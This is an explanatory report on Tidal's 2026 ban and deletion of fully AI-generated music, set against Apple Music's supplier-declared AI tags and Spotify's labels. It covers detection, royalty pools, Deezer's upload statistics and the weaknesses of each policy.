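# Tidal's Ban on AI-Generated Music and the Labels Used by Spotify and Apple Music

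## How AI-generated music reaches streaming services

On 24 November 2026 the music streaming service Tidal announced that it would delete all fully AI-generated music from its catalogue, starting on 9 December, and reject new tracks of that kind. Two larger services, Apple Music and Spotify, are keeping such music. Apple plans to label tracks whose suppliers declare that AI made a material part of them, while Spotify marks artist profiles that present an invented person and stops recommending them. Houghton (2026), in *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks*, calls Tidal the first major service to do this. The 29 million in the title is Tidal's forecast of how many tracks it will have removed by early 2027, and as of 6 December the deletions have not begun.

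### What a music generator produces

An AI music generator turns a request, usually a short text description, into a finished song. Suno and Udio are two of the best known. Elmarhar (2026) reports in *Apple Has a New Problem* that these tools produce lyrics, vocals, instrumentals and production within minutes. The result is an ordinary audio file, and most people cannot tell that AI made it. The polling firm Ipsos played two generated songs and one human song to 9,000 people for the French streaming service Deezer (2025), and 97% failed to sort them correctly.

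AI music generators produce far more songs than reach streaming services. In Ohio University's *Your new favorite band may be AI* (2025), Josh Antonuccio, director of the university's School of Media Arts and Studies, said that platforms such as Suno and Udio were producing over ten songs a second, which comes to more than 860,000 a day. A few months earlier, Deezer (2025) was receiving just over 20,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. Antonuccio gave his figure in a remark to a university news office, and Deezer is only one service, but the gap is so wide that most generated songs presumably stay with the people who asked for them.

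Music made with AI ranges from fully AI-generated to AI-assisted. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) defines fully AI-generated music as music that someone creates entirely through a generative AI platform, such as Suno or Udio. People write, perform or produce AI-assisted music with some help from AI tools, such as software that splits a recording into separate vocal and drum tracks or helps to balance a mix. Many cases fall in between. A songwriter may write the words and tune and have a generator perform them, or generate a backing track and sing over it. In its *AI Policy* before the ban, Tidal acknowledged that a track that was 99% AI-generated might carry no label, because the company acted only on wholly AI-generated recordings.

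### From the maker to the listener

Getting a song onto Apple Music or Spotify normally requires a distributor, a company that delivers recordings to streaming services for artists and labels. The maker uploads the audio, cover art and metadata (written information such as the track's title, artist name and credits) to the distributor, which sends them to the services the maker has chosen. Each service checks the delivery and adds the track to its catalogue, where listeners can search for it and the service's editors and software can recommend it. The services pay royalties to the distributor, which passes them on to the maker.

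Independent artists can also submit music to Tidal themselves through Tidal Upload and sell it directly to fans. The ban covers these uploads too.

Any declaration that AI made a track has to be delivered with the track's metadata. In March 2026, Apple introduced separate tags for AI use in the sound recording, composition, artwork and video. Spotify began testing AI credits in April. According to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*, both systems depend on what labels and distributors pass along, and Spotify's credits appear only if the artist has chosen to disclose AI use. A label based on such a statement is called a declared label. It is only as reliable as the person who made the statement, because neither the distributor nor the service was present when the song was made.

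The alternative is a detected label, which relies on software that analyses the audio. A service can run the software when a track arrives, but a distributor could also run it before delivery. Ircam Amplify, the French company whose detector Tidal uses, is urging distributors and labels to do so. In June, Tidal told distributors that it expected them to identify AI-generated content before delivery. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) reports that Tidal's November policy forbids them to deliver fully AI-generated tracks.

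AI-generated music reaches streaming services from record labels as well as from anonymous people with cheap distribution accounts. TechRadar's *‘Every label in the world is delivering AI’* takes its title from a remark by Oliver Schusser, the Apple vice-president in charge of Apple Music.

### Where a service can act

There are five things a service can do about a track it believes to be AI-generated, and most services combine several of them.

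A streaming service can refuse delivery of a track, which keeps it out of the catalogue. From 9 December, Tidal will reject any submission whose metadata identifies it as made solely by AI tools, and will use audio detection as a second check. Bandcamp, a site where artists sell music to fans, already bans anything made wholly or in substantial part by AI, according to The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music. Here’s how other streaming platforms compare* (2026).

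Labelling is the mildest of the five. The track stays available and keeps earning money, but listeners can see that it is AI-generated. Deezer began labelling in June 2025 and Tidal in July 2026. Apple's tags were optional at first. Alston (2026), in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*, reports that Apple made them compulsory in an email of 20 August 2026 and intends to show listeners a "Made With AI" label before the end of the year. Once tracks are labelled, a service can also let users decide whether to hear them. Tidal has a setting that stops labelled tracks from playing, and Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, announced a switch, due before the end of 2026, that will let Deezer's users remove them from search results.

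A harsher measure is demonetisation, in which the track remains playable but the service pays no royalties on it. Tidal did this from 29 June 2026, and barred the same music from direct sales to fans. The Next Web's *TIDAL will strip royalties from AI-generated music* (2026) explained that Tidal was targeting the financial incentive to upload, whereas labelling or hiding tracks still lets them earn royalties.

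A service can also stop recommending a track, which leaves it searchable but keeps it out of editorial playlists and automatic suggestions. Deezer relies mainly on this method, and its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, argued in Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) that it keeps the effect on royalties minimal. Spotify by default does not recommend content from profiles with its AI Persona badge, the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *苹果 Apple Music 不想放过任何一首 AI 音乐* (2026). Landymore (2026) reported in *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs* that in October Spotify also took more than 50 million songs it considered AI-generated spam out of its recommendations without deleting them.

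Deletion is the last resort. Tidal will delete everything it identifies as fully AI-generated. Deezer is more selective. It said in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that it would take down AI tracks used for streaming fraud and those that nobody had played for at least six months. An error does more harm here than at the other points, because listeners can't hear a human musician's deleted track while the service corrects the mistake, as they could if it had only been mislabeled.

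Tidal says it is the first streaming service to go this far, but whether that is true may depend on how one reads the policy of Qobuz, a smaller high-fidelity service. The Fader reports that Qobuz prohibits fully AI-generated content, while Music Business Worldwide reports that Qobuz tags such tracks and removes only those used to impersonate artists or manipulate streams. The second account seems more likely, because The Fader also reports that Qobuz tags fully AI-generated tracks across its back catalogue, which it would have little reason to do if it were about to remove them.

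### How a royalty pool works

Streaming services do not usually pay a fixed price per play. They set aside part of their revenue as a royalty pool and share it among rightsholders, usually in proportion to each one's share of all streams. Lanternier has put Deezer's pool at 70% of subscriber revenue, as The Star's *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026) reports. Deezer adjusts the proportional rule in ways meant to favour artists whom listeners value, but the basic arithmetic is simple:

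payment to a rightsholder = royalty pool × (the rightsholder's streams ÷ all streams)

Suppose a streaming service collects €10 million from subscribers in a month and puts €7 million into the royalty pool. Its subscribers play 1 billion tracks, so each stream is worth 0.7 cents, and a singer with 1 million streams is due €7,000 before any label or distributor takes a cut. If somebody then uploads a few thousand AI-generated tracks and uses bots to play them 50 million times, without bringing in any new subscription money, the pool stays at €7 million while the number of streams rises to 1.05 billion. The singer's million streams are now worth about €6,670, and the uploader collects roughly €333,000 that would otherwise have gone to other rightsholders.

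This is streaming fraud, and generators make it easier by supplying thousands of tracks at almost no cost. If the service detects the false plays and removes them from the count, the singer's payment goes back to €7,000. Deezer does this with the fraudulent streams it detects (Deezer, 2026).

Royalty shares do not depend on intent, however. A generated song that real listeners enjoy also takes a share of the pool, just as a new song by a human would. Unplayed tracks take nothing, however many arrive, and Deezer says most of the AI-generated tracks it receives are never streamed. Lost income therefore cannot be calculated from the number of tracks delivered. Large amounts of unplayed music still cost money to store and process, and may make other new music harder to find, but these harms are separate from reduced royalties.

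### How fast deliveries have grown

Deezer has the most useful public record because it has run its own detector since January 2025 and periodically publishes counts of AI-generated uploads. The first count appeared in Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer, platform reveals*. The fourth column below, calculated from the second and third, is a rough estimate of how many other tracks arrived each day.

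| Date of figure | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of daily deliveries | Other tracks a day (calculated) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 10,000 | about 10% | 90,000 | Music Business Worldwide |
| April 2025 | over 20,000 | over 18% | 91,000 | Deezer |
| September 2025 | over 30,000 | over 28% | 77,000 | Deezer |
| November 2025 | about 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 | Deezer |
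| January 2026 | about 60,000 | about 39% | 94,000 | Deezer |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | about 44% | 95,000 | Deezer |
| June 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | – | Deezer |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | – | Wendel |

The number of AI-generated tracks delivered to Deezer each day grew about ninefold in a year and a half, while deliveries of other music hardly changed. The dip in September 2025 may only reflect Deezer's rounding of its figures, but AI-generated tracks accounted for nearly all of the increase in deliveries between January 2025 and April 2026.

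Better detection probably explains some of the rise, since Deezer says its tool can now detect music from generators it was not trained on. But it cannot explain most of the rise, because better detection would reclassify tracks without changing the total, and the implied total grew from about 100,000 tracks a day to about 170,000.

Deezer said in the headline of its July announcement that AI music now makes up more than half of its deliveries, but the notes underneath limit the claim to peak days in June. On an ordinary day the share was presumably a little below half. In October Deezer repeated the June figures almost word for word, which could mean that growth has levelled off or only that Deezer reused the sentence.

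Deezer says it detected more than 42 million AI-generated tracks between January 2025 and August 2026, including 13.4 million in 2025. That leaves over 28 million for the first eight months of 2026, or nearly 120,000 a day, well above any daily figure the company has published. The total may include older tracks that the detector found already in the catalogue.

Deezer has sold its detection technology to other companies since January 2026, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem. Apple's figure is therefore a useful check. In an interview published on 22 April 2026, two days after Deezer announced its 44% figure, Schusser said that more than a third of the tracks delivered to Apple Music were "100% AI", according to AppleInsider. The distributor iMusician specifies that he meant the music arriving each month. Schusser also said that Apple had built software to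 identify AI-generated music and the model that made it. His estimate probably comes from that software, because Apple's tags were still optional at the time and were unlikely to give a full count.

"More than a third" is a lower bound, so it is consistent with Deezer's number. Tidal, using a third detector, put the share at 43% for the 90 days before its announcement. The three shares support one another reasonably well. Adding the services' track counts would not give an industry total, because a distributor can deliver the same song to all three.

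## Tidal's case for removing fully AI-generated music

Fully AI-generated music made up 43% of Tidal's deliveries over a 90-day period that began about six weeks after the company stopped paying royalties on it. Tidal's case for a ban starts from this evidence that milder rules had not stopped the uploads.

### The rules of June 2026

On 29 June Tidal published a six-point AI policy. Its definition of AI-generated music, quoted in TechRadar's *Tidal just drew a line in the sand on AI music*, included anything that generative AI had made "wholly or substantially". But Tidal penalised only wholly AI-generated tracks, meaning those in which generative AI had made every component, according to 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won’t Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music*. Tidal said on its help page that it stopped there because of the limits of detection technology and to avoid false positives, which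 are human-made tracks wrongly marked as AI-generated. It intended to extend the rules to "substantially" AI-generated recordings as detection became more reliable.

On 15 July, Tidal began showing listeners an "AI" badge beside tracks it had identified as AI-generated and removing AI-generated music that impersonated artists or involved fraud. It also stopped paying royalties on the identified tracks, but sources differ on when. Music Business Worldwide and PYMNTS's *Tidal Eliminates Royalties for Fully AI-Generated Music* both give 29 June. Tidal told 404 Media that the royalty change would begin on 15 July, and its help page gave the same date at the time. The rule probably took effect formally on 29 June but made no practical difference until Tidal's detection tools started sorting tracks on 15 July.

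In a post explaining the policy, quoted by Music Business Worldwide, Tidal's editor-in-chief, Tony Gervino, complained of inboxes full of completely AI-generated music that impersonated existing artists for money. He also wrote that Tidal was "not here to bash technological advancement". The company declined to ban the music. It said artists should be free to create with AI tools and listeners should be free to choose what they hear. By August, subscribers could use the setting that blocks tagged tracks, which also removes them from personal recommendations, usually within a day.

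Tidal left open whether AI-generated music should earn royalties if the generator's developer properly licensed the music used to build it. Tidal acknowledged the debate over this and expected it to continue.

### What changes on 9 December

Less than five months later, Tidal gave up the idea that listeners should decide for themselves. Houghton reports that it announced the ban in a statement on X, then bluntly said goodbye to AI music. According to Giella, Robert Andersen, who leads Tidal at its parent company Block, wrote in a separate post that tagging and demonetising the music had not been enough.

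From 9 December, Tidal will refuse new fully AI-generated tracks and start deleting those already in its catalogue, which it expects to finish by the beginning of 2027. Distributors, which in June only had to identify such music, may no longer send it.

Tidal will still allow AI-assisted music. According to Houghton, it will also take no action over AI-generated compositions, so a band can itself record a song whose words and tune came from an AI generator and keep the recording on Tidal.

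Houghton adds that Tidal is limiting the ban to wholly AI-generated recordings "for now". The extension to "substantially" AI-generated music planned in the summer would have meant more badges and fewer royalties. Extending the ban to this music would be a much bigger step, because Tidal would delete recordings that people had partly made. Neither Houghton nor Giella reports a plan to do this.

Tidal will identify AI-generated tracks by their metadata and with Ircam Amplify's audio detector. In June, Tidal would tell TechRadar only that it was working with an external partner. Ircam Amplify claims a false-positive rate below 0.02%, but Boles (2026) points out in *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* that this figure comes from the vendor, not an audit.

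The metadata check depends on honest distributors, and the ban gives them a reason to be less honest. Tidal will refuse a track declared as fully AI-generated, but its detector may miss the same track if nobody declares it. This is presumably why Tidal also forbade distributors to deliver such tracks, so that delivering one undeclared breaks the rules. But neither Houghton nor Giella mentions a penalty.

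Tidal's appeal process may not cover every musician whose track it tags by mistake. In June, Tidal told artists who disputed a tag to contact its support team, which might consider information about how they had made the track. By August, it had an appeal form for artists whose track it had wrongly identified as wholly AI-generated and who "did not use AI to create the recording". Read literally, this excludes musicians who used AI for only part of a song that Tidal tagged as wholly AI-generated, even though Tidal's rules allow partly AI-generated music.

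Tidal designed that form to correct a badge. Boles found no mention of an appeals process in any report of the ban, and as of 6 December Tidal appears to have announced none for tracks that it deletes or refuses. Artists who made those tracks may still be able to use the August form, but Tidal has not publicly assured them that they can, or that it will restore a track if they win.

### What Tidal's figures measure

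Tidal and Andersen supported the announcement with an unusually large set of numbers. Houghton gives them most fully.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 43% | Share of all tracks delivered over the previous 90 days that Tidal detected as wholly AI-generated |
| Over 60% | The same share on one day, 6 November, when it was highest |
| About 27 million | Tracks in the catalogue that carried Tidal's AI tag at the time of the announcement |
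| 6.3% | Those tagged tracks as a share of the catalogue |
| 94% | Share of the tagged tracks that Tidal attributes to Suno |
| 96% | Share of the tagged tracks that nobody had played in the previous three months |
| Over 65,000 | Tracks that Tidal had already removed automatically because it suspected them of impersonating an artist's name |
| About 29 million | Andersen's forecast of total deletions by early 2027 |
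| 80,000 to 85,000 | Andersen's forecast of refused submissions per day |

The AI share of new deliveries is almost seven times the AI share of the catalogue, because the catalogue also contains music recorded before AI generators existed. If the 27 million AI tracks make up 6.3% of the catalogue, Tidal holds about 430 million tracks.

None of these figures covers the months before July, so nobody outside Tidal can tell whether withholding royalties slowed deliveries a little or had no effect. But the 43% figure shows that a large amount of AI-generated music kept arriving.

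The reports also differ on the size of the deletion. *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (Resnikoff, 2026) puts it at roughly 27 million, the number of tagged tracks, while most other outlets repeat Andersen's 29 million. Boles notes that no report explains the gap. New deliveries could account for part of it. At 80,000 to 85,000 a day, about 1.2 million more AI-generated tracks would reach Tidal between 24 November and 9 December, bringing the total to a little over 28 million. The rest may be rounding, or older tracks that Tidal has not yet identified.

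Andersen's forecast of daily refusals is plausible because it is close to the nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day that Deezer reports. At 43% of deliveries, it implies that Tidal receives between 185,000 and 200,000 tracks a day. However, Andersen seems to assume that distributors will keep sending music that Tidal has banned. If they comply, refusals will fall well below 80,000, which would suggest the ban is working.

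Reports differ on the impersonation figure. Stereogum's *Tidal Bans AI-Generated Music* (2026) and Sam (2026), in *TIDAL to Ban Fully AI-Generated Music, Set to Remove 29 Million Songs*, both give 60,000 and cite Tidal's social-media posts, while Giella and Houghton give more than 65,000. Even the higher figure is only about a quarter of one per cent of the 27 million tagged tracks. The figure concerns artists' names, so it may not include tracks that imitate a singer's voice under an invented name.

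The 94% attributed to Suno comes to about 25 million tracks, so the ban overwhelmingly affects one company's output. Tidal's detector presumably attributed these tracks, and if it recognises Suno's output more reliably than other generators', Suno's true share is lower.

Tidal relies most heavily on the finding that 96% of the tagged tracks had no plays in the last three months. Andersen overstates this in writing that these songs "receive zero plays at all". Many of the tracks had not been available for the full three months. If deliveries ran at 80,000 a day throughout the 90 days, more than 7 million of the 27 million tagged tracks arrived during that time. The published figures also include no equivalent for human-made music, much of which may go unplayed too. The 96% is good evidence that subscribers would hardly notice the deletions, but without that comparison it is weaker evidence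 that AI-generated music is uniquely unwanted.

### Why Tidal says deletion is necessary

Tidal's main argument, in the statement that Landymore quotes, is that there is so much AI-generated music that the authentic music and artists its subscribers are looking for "get buried". Tidal anticipated the objection that most new musicians also start without listeners. It agreed that songs do not always catch on immediately and that artists need time to build a following, but said that the volume of AI-generated music made it a different case.

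This distinction is reasonable because a band can record only so many songs in a year, while one person with a generator can upload thousands. If a service gives every new track the same chance of finding an audience, most of those chances go to whoever uploads the most. Services can be patient with unknown musicians partly because musicians can make only a limited amount of music.

The summer rules did little about the volume of AI-generated music. Withholding royalties works only if uploaders change their behavior, and Tidal alone has little power to make them. Distributors send the same track to several services, so an uploader who hopes to earn money from Spotify has little reason to leave Tidal out. The AI badge informs listeners who have already come across a track, and the off switch helps only those who turn it on. Deletion works regardless of what uploaders want and requires no effort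 from subscribers.

Tidal's other main complaint is impersonation, which it says is growing, confuses fans and takes streams and royalties from artists. Under the June rules, it could already remove such tracks, but only if it suspected that a particular track was deceptive or fraudulent. Under the ban, it only needs to establish that AI made the whole recording, which is probably easier for software to determine than whether an unfamiliar profile belongs to a real musician with a similar name. The ban would also catch fully AI-generated impersonations that Tidal's existing checks miss.

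Andersen expects artists and listeners to welcome the decision because so few of the songs get any plays. On this view, subscribers lose almost nothing, even if the benefit to musicians is uncertain. Tidal promised that musicians' work will not be "buried under tracks no one asked for".

The argument about royalties is weaker than the one about discovery. A track that nobody plays doesn't take streams from other tracks, and Tidal has withheld royalties from tagged tracks since July. Landymore writes that the AI-generated deliveries would have reduced musicians' revenue had Tidal not removed them, but Telecompaper's *Tidal bans music track submissions generated entirely by AI* reports that Tidal had already taken them out of the royalty pool. AI-generated tracks that the detector misses can still earn money, and the ban won't stop them either unless their distributors hold them back.

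The remaining reason to remove these tracks is that they clutter the catalog. Deleting them will save Tidal money, as Houghton and Boles both note, but it is harder to say how much they hide human musicians. None of Tidal's figures shows how often AI-generated tracks appear above human ones in search results, or whether new artists have lost plays as deliveries have grown. Tracks with no plays are unlikely to rank high in lists or results based on popularity. If they hide other music, they more likely do so in lists of new releases and in searches for artists' names.

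The remaining 4% of tagged tracks, a little over a million, are the difficult part of the decision because any loss to listeners will come from removing them. Somebody played each of them within the last three months, although Tidal has not said how often, and some of the plays may have come from bots. 404 Media reports that two AI-generated acts, The Velvet Sundown and Breaking Rust, have millions of listens on Spotify, and both were on Tidal at the end of June. If Tidal finds that AI made every component of their recordings, it will delete songs that some people chose to hear. In June, Tidal defended listeners' choice to hear such music. In November, Andersen argued that hardly anyone chooses it, which is true of the catalogue as a whole but does not address the loss to the people who do.

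The ban also makes the question about licensed generators moot. Houghton describes no exception for them, so Tidal will apparently remove a fully AI-generated song even if every rightsholder behind the generator has given permission and been paid.

### Why a small service can afford the step

Tidal has fewer listeners to lose than its main rivals and a clearer idea of who they are. None of the reports of the ban that Boles reviewed gives Tidal's subscriber numbers, but 404 Media says Apple Music, YouTube and Spotify dominate the market. Tidal offers lossless audio, which is compressed without discarding any of the recording, and ChannelNews' *Tidal Cracks Down On AI Music With New Labels And Royalty Ban* says it has long aimed its service at audiophiles and "music purists". These listeners are presumably less likely than most to miss anonymous AI-generated tracks.

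Tidal has courted musicians for just as long. The Scandinavian company Aspiro launched the service in 2010, according to Giella, and a company owned by the rapper Jay-Z bought it in 2015. Jay-Z relaunched it with Beyoncé, Rihanna, Madonna and other stars as co-owners. Sam reports that Jack Dorsey's payments company Square, now called Block, bought a majority stake in 2021 in a deal initially worth $297 million. Jay-Z still sits on the board.

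More recently Tidal has turned to independent musicians, and since August it has let eligible artists sell music and merchandise directly to fans without paying a platform fee. Tidal wants these artists to open shops on its site, so it has an obvious interest in keeping out mass-produced competition. Houghton sees the ban as a bet that a catalogue of human music will set Tidal apart. The company would therefore have had reason to announce the ban even if the evidence of burial were thin, though this commercial motive does not make its argument wrong.

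Boles argues that the ban is easy for Tidal because so few of the AI-generated tracks have any plays, and that it would be much harder for a service where such tracks earned real streams. A general ban could also complicate Spotify's plans. In May, Spotify announced a feature with Universal Music Group that will let fans make licensed AI covers and remixes of songs by participating artists.

Low listening alone cannot explain the ban, though. Deezer says that fully AI-generated music accounts for only 1% to 3% of its streams and that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Deezer has kept most of this music, even though it too could delete most of it without many subscribers noticing. Tidal's small size and particular audience made a ban easier, but its management still had to decide that a catalogue of human music was worth the risk of deleting some of that music by mistake.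 This risk matters especially to Tidal because mistaken deletions would hurt the musicians it is trying to attract.

### Whether Tidal is the first

Andersen wrote, "We are the first DSP to do so," and encouraged other companies to follow. DSP stands for digital service provider, the industry's name for a streaming service, so the claim is only about streaming services.

Bandcamp banned AI-generated music more than ten months earlier than Tidal. Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026) reports that Bandcamp announced the policy on Reddit on 13 January. Its ban is broader than Tidal's because it also covers music made "in substantial part" by AI, which Tidal has so far not banned. Bandcamp also forbids using AI to impersonate other artists or styles.

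According to Engadget's *Bandcamp prohibits music made ‘wholly or in substantial part’ by AI*, Bandcamp's staff may remove music that they only suspect is AI-generated, and users can report tracks to them. This lets staff judge cases that a detector cannot settle, but it also lets them act on less evidence. Tidal's rule is narrower, and software can apply it to tens of millions of tracks.

Andersen's claim still holds because Bandcamp is a different kind of business from Tidal. CMS's *AI-Generated Music* (2026) notes that Bandcamp calls itself an online record store and music community. Fans go there to buy music from particular artists, while Tidal's subscribers pay for access to a whole catalogue.

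Qobuz is harder to dismiss because it is a subscription streaming service like Tidal. It published an AI charter in February 2026, and that month *French music streaming service Qobuz bans AI generated music* quoted its promise of a "zero-tolerance policy" on AI-generated content. Qobuz still accepts music by people who use AI for mixing, mastering or help with composition. Paul reports in *Qobuz cracks down on AI-generated tracks* that it also reserves the right to refuse or remove content based on signals other than AI detection.

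The charter's wording supports The Fader's account of a prohibition, but Qobuz's practice seems closer to the milder policy that Music Business Worldwide describes. Giella also groups Qobuz with Deezer as services that label AI-generated music and keep it out of recommendations. Qobuz may therefore have been the first streaming service to declare AI-generated music unwelcome, nine months before Tidal. But Tidal appears to be the first to promise to delete all the fully AI-generated music it can find, including music it had already accepted.

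## Apple Music's case for labels declared by suppliers

Apple Music will keep the fully AI-generated music that Tidal plans to delete, and it plans to add AI labels based on suppliers' declarations. Apple has its own detection software but has not said that it will use the software to decide which tracks get a label.

### What suppliers declare

Apple introduced its declarations, called Transparency Tags, on 4 March 2026 in a newsletter to industry partners, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags*. Labels and distributors could start using the tags at once, and Apple said it would later require them on new deliveries. Wieduwilt, in *Apple Music’s new AI tagging rule affects 4 content categories*, wrongly told musicians in March that the tags were already mandatory, and iPhone in Canada's *Labels Must Disclose AI-Generated Songs on Apple Music* (2026)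 repeated the error in April.

Each AI tag is a short entry in the metadata file that a supplier sends to Apple, alongside the entries for title, genre and credits. Apple (2026) defines the tags in its technical specification for suppliers. It started with four tags and added a fifth, Persona, in October. The examples below are illustrations and do not come from Apple.

| Tag | When the supplier should apply it | Example |
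|---|---|---|
| Track | AI generated a material portion of the sound recording | A songwriter has a generator perform a song |
| Composition | AI generated a material portion of the lyrics or another part of the composition | A band records a chatbot's lyrics |
| Artwork | AI generated a material portion of the album's still or moving cover art | A human-made album has an AI-generated cover |
| Music Video | AI generated a material portion of the visuals | A singer releases an AI-generated video for a human-made song |
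| Persona | AI generated a realistic human image for an artist who does not exist | A producer releases music behind an invented singer's face |

Suppliers can apply several tags to one release. A song that Suno generated from a one-line request needs both the Track and Composition tags, but if a person wrote the words and tune and Suno only performed them, the song needs just the Track tag. Apple asks about more kinds of AI use than Tidal does, since Tidal takes no action over AI-generated compositions.

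The Persona tag applies when an artist's public identity centres on a human being who is not a real, living person but looks realistic enough to pass for one. It doesn't depend on how the music was made, so a human songwriter who uses an AI-generated face as their public image would need it. A cartoon rabbit with a catalogue of Suno songs would not need the Persona tag, although its songs would still need the other tags.

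### From optional to compulsory

On 20 August Apple emailed its suppliers again, telling them they "will be required" to include the tags wherever AI created "a material portion of the content", as 9to5Mac's *Apple Music will soon get visible labels for AI-generated content* reports. The rule includes tracks that Apple calls AI-platform-generated, meaning "anything that is primarily derived from a generative AI service".

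In March, Apple let each partner "determine what qualifies as AI content", in wording quoted by 9to5Mac. Under the new definition, a distributor can no longer use that discretion to leave a clear case, such as a finished Suno song, untagged.

Apple has not published an equally clear definition of "a material portion". Wieduwilt asked in March whether it covered AI mastering, generated drum loops or stem separation, which splits a recording into its parts. Apple's own definition of the Track tag mentions only generation, although SoundGuys describes the tag as covering recordings that AI "generated or modified". Mastering and stem separation change existing sound, so they probably need no tag. It is less clear whether a generated drum loop that runs through a whole song needs one. RouteNote (2026), a distributor, explains only that some uses of AI may not lead to a label.

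It is also unclear when the obligation began. The day after the email, *À son tour, Apple Music durcit le ton sur les morceaux générés* (Belfiore, 2026) reported that the tags were no longer optional. Yet Apple still marks them as optional in its October specification and adds, "If omitted, none is assumed."

"Optional" probably describes the file format, not the supplier's duty. Apple's systems must accept releases without AI tags because most human-made releases will have none. The specification treats explicit lyrics similarly: the entry is optional, and Apple assumes that a track without one is neither explicit nor a cleaned-up version. Apple automatically rejects a package if an audio file doesn't match its checksum, a code that reveals damaged or altered files. But the format check can't catch a supplier who leaves out an AI tag, because the package looks the same as one of human-made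 music.

The rule may not apply to older music. In March, Apple let labels tag music they had already released but apparently did not require it, Stereogum reported. The parts of the August email that news outlets quoted do not mention older music. If the March policy still holds, many AI-generated songs delivered before the rule took effect will stay unlabelled unless their suppliers choose to tag them.

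### The "Made With AI" label

The visible labels that Apple promised for "later this year" do not appear to have launched by 6 December. Stereogum's *Apple Music Will Also Now Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026) noted that Apple gave no specific date, so its own deadline is the end of December. When Tidal announced its ban on 24 November, MacRumors' *Tidal Bans AI Music, While Apple Music Sticks to Labels* (2026) contrasted the two policies in its headline, but the headline does not show that listeners could already see a label. Apple listed Replay, its year-end listening feature, among its Apple Music news on 30 November and had listed nothing about AI labels by then. This evidence is only suggestive, because Apple could have begun a partial or unannounced release.

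Apple has given the label's wording but does not seem to have said where it will appear. It could be next to a song's title, on the album page or in the credits, where few people would look. Alston expects it on tagged music, compositions, artwork and videos.

If Apple shows the same "Made With AI" label in all those cases, listeners will learn much less than suppliers declare. A band that played every note of an album but used an AI-generated cover might get the same label as someone who generated the whole album. Apple could avoid this by showing which tag led to the label, since it already collects that information. "Made With AI" could also describe either "AI-generated" or "AI-assisted" music, for which a recording industry coalition had proposed separate labels, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Music to introduce 'Made With AI' labels for AI-generated music* (2026).

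### Why Apple relies on suppliers

Apple's main argument is that content providers are "best positioned to know how their content was created", as it wrote in the August email quoted by Stereogum.

This argument is a good one when people made the music partly with AI. Audio software may recognise a synthetic voice, but when a real band plays a song, nobody can tell from the recording whether a person or a chatbot wrote the words, so the information has to come from someone involved. A system that relied only on detection would have to leave out the Composition tag.

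The argument is weaker for distributors than for record labels. A small label usually knows its artists and may have paid for the studio, but a distributor that takes uploads from thousands of strangers knows only what they tell it.

Apple also argued in its March newsletter that labels and distributors "must take an active role in reporting" AI-created content. Oliver Schusser, the head of Apple Music, made the same point in an April interview with the trade magazine Billboard. iPhone in Canada summarises the position as putting the burden of disclosure squarely on labels and content providers. The argument has some merit, because the supplier chose to deliver the track and collects the money from it. Also, if streaming services each had to work out how the same song was made, they might reach different answers.

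Apple's third reason is that tags will help the industry develop rules for AI music. Apple called tagging "the first step in giving the music industry the data and tools needed" for thoughtful AI policies, according to Music Business Worldwide. It also said the tags would help the industry agree on rules "that work for everyone". Apple remains free to adopt stricter rules later. Waiting is easier for Apple because fully AI-generated music attracts less than 0.5% of listening on the service, according to Schusser.

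By August Apple was putting more weight on its subscribers. It said it wanted to "provide listeners with as much transparency as possible", 9to5Mac reports. In March suppliers were filling in tags that only the industry would see. The visible label lets listeners use the same information when choosing what to play, though Apple has not announced a setting like Tidal's that would stop labelled tracks from playing.

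Apple does not appear to penalize tracks that are honestly tagged. Neither the published quotations from the August email nor the tags' entries in Apple's specification mention lower royalties or exclusion from recommendations. Presumably, tagged music still earns the usual share of the royalty pool and Apple's editors and software can still recommend it, though Apple does not seem to have publicly promised either. Wieduwilt warns that honest musicians risk having Apple's algorithms suppress their songs, but offers no evidence that Apple does this.

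### When a supplier does not declare

In March, PPC Land's *Apple Music's new AI tags put the honesty burden on labels* raised the objection that labels and distributors might choose not to declare AI involvement. A supplier who expects a tag to put listeners off has a reason to omit it. Wieduwilt adds that honest musicians may over-report while dishonest ones ignore the rule. Listeners may then take a missing tag as a sign that people made the song, which would make a dishonest supplier's track more convincing than it was before the tags existed.

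The incentive to omit the tag is strongest for uploaders with real audiences, whose honesty matters most to listeners. Someone who presents generated songs as a human singer's work could lose fans as soon as the label appears. Uploaders who use bots to play their tracks have no listeners to put off, though a truthful tag might still attract Apple's attention.

Music Business Worldwide found no enforcement mechanism or cross-checking in Apple's March system, and MacRumors' *Apple Music Rolling Out Disclosure Tags for AI-Made Songs* (2026) reached the same conclusion. In April, Schusser described Apple's detector, disproving Stereogum's earlier report that Apple was not developing one. By August, according to Belfiore, Apple was saying that it could verify the tags.

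Apple can probably do this on a large scale. It presumably already runs the detector on all new music, or at least on a large sample, since Schusser estimated the AI share of its deliveries in April. Apple could then easily look for tracks that the detector marks as AI-generated but the supplier has not tagged. The check would work best on fully AI-generated recordings. It would help little with the Composition tag, for the same reason that Apple needs suppliers to declare compositions.

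Apple has not disclosed what it does when the tag and the detector disagree. MacDailyNews argues that Apple should add the "Made With AI" label itself whenever a supplier fails to declare AI use. Apple already has a precedent in genres, which suppliers also choose and which it compared to AI tags in March. In its specification, Apple reserves the right to reassign a genre, but the entries for the AI tags include no similar provision.

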